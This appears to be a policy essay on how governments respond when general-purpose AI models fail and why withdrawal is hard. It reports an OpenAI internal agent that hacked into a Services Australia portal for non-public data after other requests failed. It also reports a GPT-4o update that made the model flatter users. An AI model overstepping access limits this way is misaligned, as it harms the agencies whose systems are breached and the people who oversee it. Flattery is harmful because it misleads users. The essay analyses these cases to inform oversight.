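In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. An agent is a program built on a general-purpose model that carries out a task without a person directing each step. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

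OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but three other government systems may have been compromised, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took too long to reveal the breach, according to WJCT News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

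The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia had not bought it, but other Australian agencies were OpenAI customers. Startup Daily (2025) reported that Treasury had signed a one-year contract worth A$50,000 and the Commonwealth Grants Commission one worth A$25,000. Both were below the A$80,000 threshold for open bidding. The government was also developing an assistant for its staff that runs on models including ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*.

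No Australian agency appears to have suspended OpenAI after the Medicare portal breach. The company apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government moved to retire only its own vulnerable systems, and it sped up that work after the breach (The Queenslander, *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech*, 2026).

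In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but its conduct since then constructive, and recommended working with the company's task force and exploring staff exchanges with AI firms. None of the review's chapters is about purchasing.

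There is a good case for keeping OpenAI's products after this failure. Cancelling ChatGPT would not have stopped an agent that OpenAI was running for its own purposes. According to the review, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had since revealed comparable incidents, so switching to it would not obviously have reduced the risk. Lock-in explains little, since the two contracts were worth A$75,000 in total. But OpenAI was responsible for the late disclosure, and a customer could fairly count that against it at renewal. The Grants Commission's contract was due to expire at about the time the breach became public, and it is unclear whether the commission renewed it.

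### Grok and New York's business chatbot

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours, reversed it and apologised. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced contracts with xAI, Google and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon must have chosen xAI before the posts appeared, but it could have delayed the announcement.

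The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, reacted more strongly at first. In August, Wired reported that the agency had dropped xAI from a planned round of cheap offers because of the posts. It later reported that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back. In September, the agency announced that federal agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents. The failure therefore seems to have delayed xAI in the civilian market by about 11 weeks.

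Customers have a fair reason to stay with a vendor that can undo a bad change within a day. But the vendor could make another bad change just as quickly, so before signing, a buyer would need to find out how the company tests its changes. There is no public sign that the Pentagon did so.

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 The Markup, an investigative news site, found it telling employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while the city added warnings and worked on its answers.

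New York City barely depended on the chatbot, since the same information was on ordinary web pages. But it stayed up for almost two more years, until Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he would shut it down. He called it unusable and said closing it would save about half a million dollars while the city faced a large budget gap, so its failure was not his only reason. Chicago's gunshot sensors ended in much the same way, under a new mayor who had no reason to defend them.

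### When staff and consultants bring the model in

Agencies can also be exposed to a general-purpose model they never bought. In August 2025, academics found invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment in a A$439,000 report that Deloitte had written for Australia's employment department. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. That December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government does not appear to have removed Deloitte from the list.

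An outside regulator was stricter in an earlier case in Victoria, Australia. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT while preparing a court report that presented evidence of abuse as a sign of good parenting. The state's information commissioner found a serious breach of privacy rules and ordered the department to block child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools for two years (OVIC, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024).

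The order also covered rival products, which made sense because the worker had used a chatbot for a task that no chatbot should do. It was easy to follow because caseworkers had always written these reports themselves and could continue to do so.

### Maven after the strike on Minab

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to sort intelligence and find targets. At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which draws on press reports citing US officials, blames outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

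What the Pentagon should do depends on the cause, which outsiders cannot determine. If an old record still listed the school as a military site, the Pentagon would need better records, because another company's software would have passed on the same error. If Maven produced targets faster than officers could check them, the Pentagon would need to slow the system down or restrict it.

The Pentagon kept Maven, and in March 2026 Reuters reported that the deputy defence secretary had ordered that it become a "program of record", a status that gives a system stable long-term funding. Officials had probably been preparing that step before the war, but the department increased its dependence on Maven before it had published any account of what went wrong at Minab.

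### The Pentagon removes Claude

Anthropic's Claude, which also ran inside Maven, is the only general-purpose model that a large agency is known to have pulled out of daily use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

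That deadline fell at the start of September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). As of 11 September, it expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because the model was built into several systems, according to a South Korean article, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

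Two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's methods. On 27 August Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She struck down a parallel designation under another law and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), and the lawsuits were about how far the government could go in punishing a supplier it had stopped using.

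The Pentagon stopped using Claude for political reasons, or at least over contract terms, so the case doesn't show how the Pentagon responds to failure. It is, however, the best available measure of how long a large agency takes to replace a general-purpose model it relies on. The move took seven months, while Michigan took four years to replace its unemployment system after choosing a new vendor. During those seven months, some of them at war, the Pentagon kept using a product it had formally called a significant risk. It might have moved faster if Claude had been giving dangerously wrong answers, though the work of replacing it would have been the same.

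| Episode | How much the agency relied on it | What the agency did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australia | Small contracts and a staff chat service | Kept OpenAI; tightened its own security | No withdrawal |
| Grok, Pentagon | None yet | Announced a contract six days later | No withdrawal |
| Grok, civilian agencies | None yet | Left it out, then offered it about 11 weeks later | Failure, then politics |
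| New York chatbot | Very little | Kept it almost two years, then announced its closure | Cost and failure, under a new mayor |
| ChatGPT, Victorian child protection | Very little | Blocked it and similar tools | Failure, by a regulator's order |
| Maven | Heavy | Kept it and made it permanent | No withdrawal; cause disputed |
| Claude, Pentagon | Heavy | Replaced it in seven months | Terms of use |

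The agencies that dropped a vendor because of a failure had hardly used its product. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the earlier cases in policing and child welfare.

### Offers of a dollar or less

Many agencies are becoming more dependent on these models at almost no initial cost. ProPublica reported that in 2025 the Trump administration announced that federal agencies could use ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. Anthropic also made a $1 offer, which it extended by a month to 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

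Switching-cost theory predicts a very low first price followed by a higher one. Suppose an agency with 20,000 staff would normally pay $20 per person per month, or $4.8 million a year. If changing vendors would cost it $1 million, the incumbent could charge up to $5.8 million when the introductory offer ends and still keep the contract. A vendor that gave away the first year would recover much of the discount in later years.

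Federal agencies had a similar experience in the early 2020s, when Microsoft offered them a "free" security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks. Once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor would have been slow and expensive, so they had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to help the government defend itself.

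The comparison may exaggerate the danger for chatbots. A security product runs beneath all of an agency's other systems, while a chatbot takes in text and returns it, and most staff could learn a rival's version in a day. Several companies are also offering chatbots at low prices. An agency that lets its staff use two of them will know what it could switch to, whereas New York's police never learned what alternatives they had for gunshot detection.

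Software agents will probably be harder to move to a different model. An agency has to connect an agent to its databases, decide what it may change, write instructions that suit one model and test the result. If it switched models, it would have to repeat, or at least recheck, most of that work. Vendors also tend to charge for agents by use, and the General Services Administration has warned that such costs "can grow quickly". The first cheap offers are only now running out, so there is little evidence yet on what agencies pay afterwards or how many leave.

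Agencies can reduce this dependence by buying models through a shared platform. Australia's GovAI gives agencies access to many models without separate deals with each vendor, and its planners wanted it to prevent lock-in, according to *Tools*, part of the government's AI plan. It now offers models from Google, Nvidia and the company Writer as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, iTnews reported in *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. An agency that connects its software to GovAI rather than directly to OpenAI can change models without changing suppliers.

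### Why safety plans rely on withdrawal

Developers cannot test a general-purpose model on everything that people will ask of it. Safety plans therefore rely on someone being able to switch the model off or go back to an older one if a serious fault appears after release. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a way to do this that borrows from how companies respond to cyberattacks. A developer would prepare a plan, monitor how people use the model, and correct problems when they appear. Corrections could range from blocking particular users to removing a feature or shutting the model down completely.

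Under the proposal, developers would keep control of access to their models, because a company cannot recall a model once others have copies. They would also warn business customers that service may stop at short notice. Some developers have made similar promises. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic said it would withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not contain the model's risk.

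If a fault does a steady amount of harm each day, the total harm is roughly

H = r × (d + c + w)

The harm from a faulty model depends on how much harm it does per day and how long it takes for somebody to detect the fault, decide what to do and remove the model. The slow stage has differed from case to case. OpenAI took 54 days to record what its agent had done in Australia. New York City took almost two years to decide to close its chatbot, which it could have switched off in an afternoon. At the Pentagon, the slow stage was removing the model.

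The formula does not apply to a single disaster. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's records does most of its damage before anyone can react, and withdrawing it only prevents the next break-in. Withdrawal is therefore a better safeguard against bad advice that builds up over months than against one irreversible act. Even against bad advice, how well it works depends on several differences between these models and the systems agencies bought before.

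| Feature | Older systems | General-purpose models | Does the change make leaving easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Often one or two | Several with similar products | Yes |
| What replacement involves | Rebuilding rules or hardware | Changing the model behind the same screen, plus new tests | Yes for chat, less so for agents |
| Who can switch it off | Usually the agency | The agency, and often the developer | Yes, where the developer hosts it |
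| Range of tasks | One | Many, some unrecorded | No |
| Staff skills | Workers often kept doing the job | Workers may stop practising it | No |
| Security approval | Mattered for some | Needed for each model on sensitive work | No |
| Rivalry between states | Rarely a factor | A reason to keep using AI | No |

### What makes these models easier to withdraw

Competition is the biggest advantage agencies have when they buy general-purpose AI. Sacramento's police said only one other company could supply the kind of gunshot detection they wanted, and states have few choices for benefits systems. The Pentagon, by contrast, had three large companies ready to replace Claude. A government with that many options can credibly threaten to leave, which should also make vendors fix faults faster.

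But having several suppliers does not help much if their models share the same fault. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, and the Australian review noted comparable incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency whose model fails might therefore have to stop using this kind of AI for the task, as Victoria's child protection staff did.

The other advantage is that a company running a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, began reversing it on 28 April, and took about a day to complete the rollback. Agencies that bought MiDAS or ShotSpotter could not have got a fix nearly as fast from their vendors. OpenAI said that some of its testers had felt before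 the release that the model was slightly off, but that it went ahead because the other results looked good.

The rollback was easy partly because users got back a version they had liked a few days earlier. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A developer that withdraws a dangerous but popular model will face similar pressure, and government customers with large contracts will have more influence than individual users.

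Central control also weakens when governments run models on their own machines. Australia hosts GovAI's models within the country. Some, such as Google's Gemma, are open models that anyone can download, so their developers cannot recall them and withdrawal is up to the government. The Department of Finance could remove a failing model from the whole platform, which would be quicker than asking each agency to act. But withdrawal would again be a political decision, and officials have been slow to make such decisions about older systems.

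The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's control over Claude, citing the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The appeals court answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but held that its motives were legally irrelevant.

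This undermines the safety argument where it is most needed. A developer that promises to withdraw a dangerous model must keep the power to do so, which the court treated as a risk to national security. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company in that position has good reason to give the military a model that the company cannot easily change or stop.

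### What makes them harder to withdraw

The more tasks a model does, the more an agency has to replace at once. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's choice of a "clean break" because the alternative was to examine every use of Claude by each of its main contractors, which would be slow and expensive. A department can stop using a model completely without a list of its uses, though this is inconvenient. But if it learns that the model is unreliable at, say, translating witness statements, it cannot restrict that use without knowing who is doing it. The agency might then keep the model everywhere or remove it everywhere, and keeping it would be much less work.

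Staff may also lose the skills they would need to go back to working without AI. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before the centres introduced it to 22% afterwards. Other things may have changed at those centres over the same months, and the finding may not apply to office work. But child welfare agencies could drop their scores because hotline workers had kept making the decisions. If caseworkers let a model write their reports for five years, the department will find it harder to have them write their own again.

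Security approval also makes it harder to leave a vendor, because an agency can only switch to a model that its government has cleared. iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* reported that Australia's Home Affairs department had only recently cleared OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for use with official information. Established suppliers such as Microsoft and Google already had a certification that exempted them from further checks. In the US, Microsoft spent five years seeking federal approval for one large cloud service, according to ProPublica. The programme that granted it has since lost many of its staff, and former employees call it little more than a rubber stamp. Faster approval makes switching easier, but the government then knows less about the new product.

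Agencies can prepare by getting a second model approved and tested before they need it. That costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and an agency that pays $1 for its first model may see no reason to spend much more on a backup.

Rivalry between states affects even agencies that could manage without a particular vendor. The Pentagon replaced Claude but did not consider going without a similar model while it looked for a replacement. In upholding the ban, the appeals court described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. A commander who shares that view will see a safety shutdown as a hazard, particularly if an adversary's models are still running.

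Smaller countries have a different problem because they depend on companies based elsewhere. The Australian review recommended that the government keep encouraging leading AI firms to set up research and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. That is a sensible aim for a country with no leading AI developer of its own, but the policy would also give the government a reason to keep using a company that had just opened a laboratory there.
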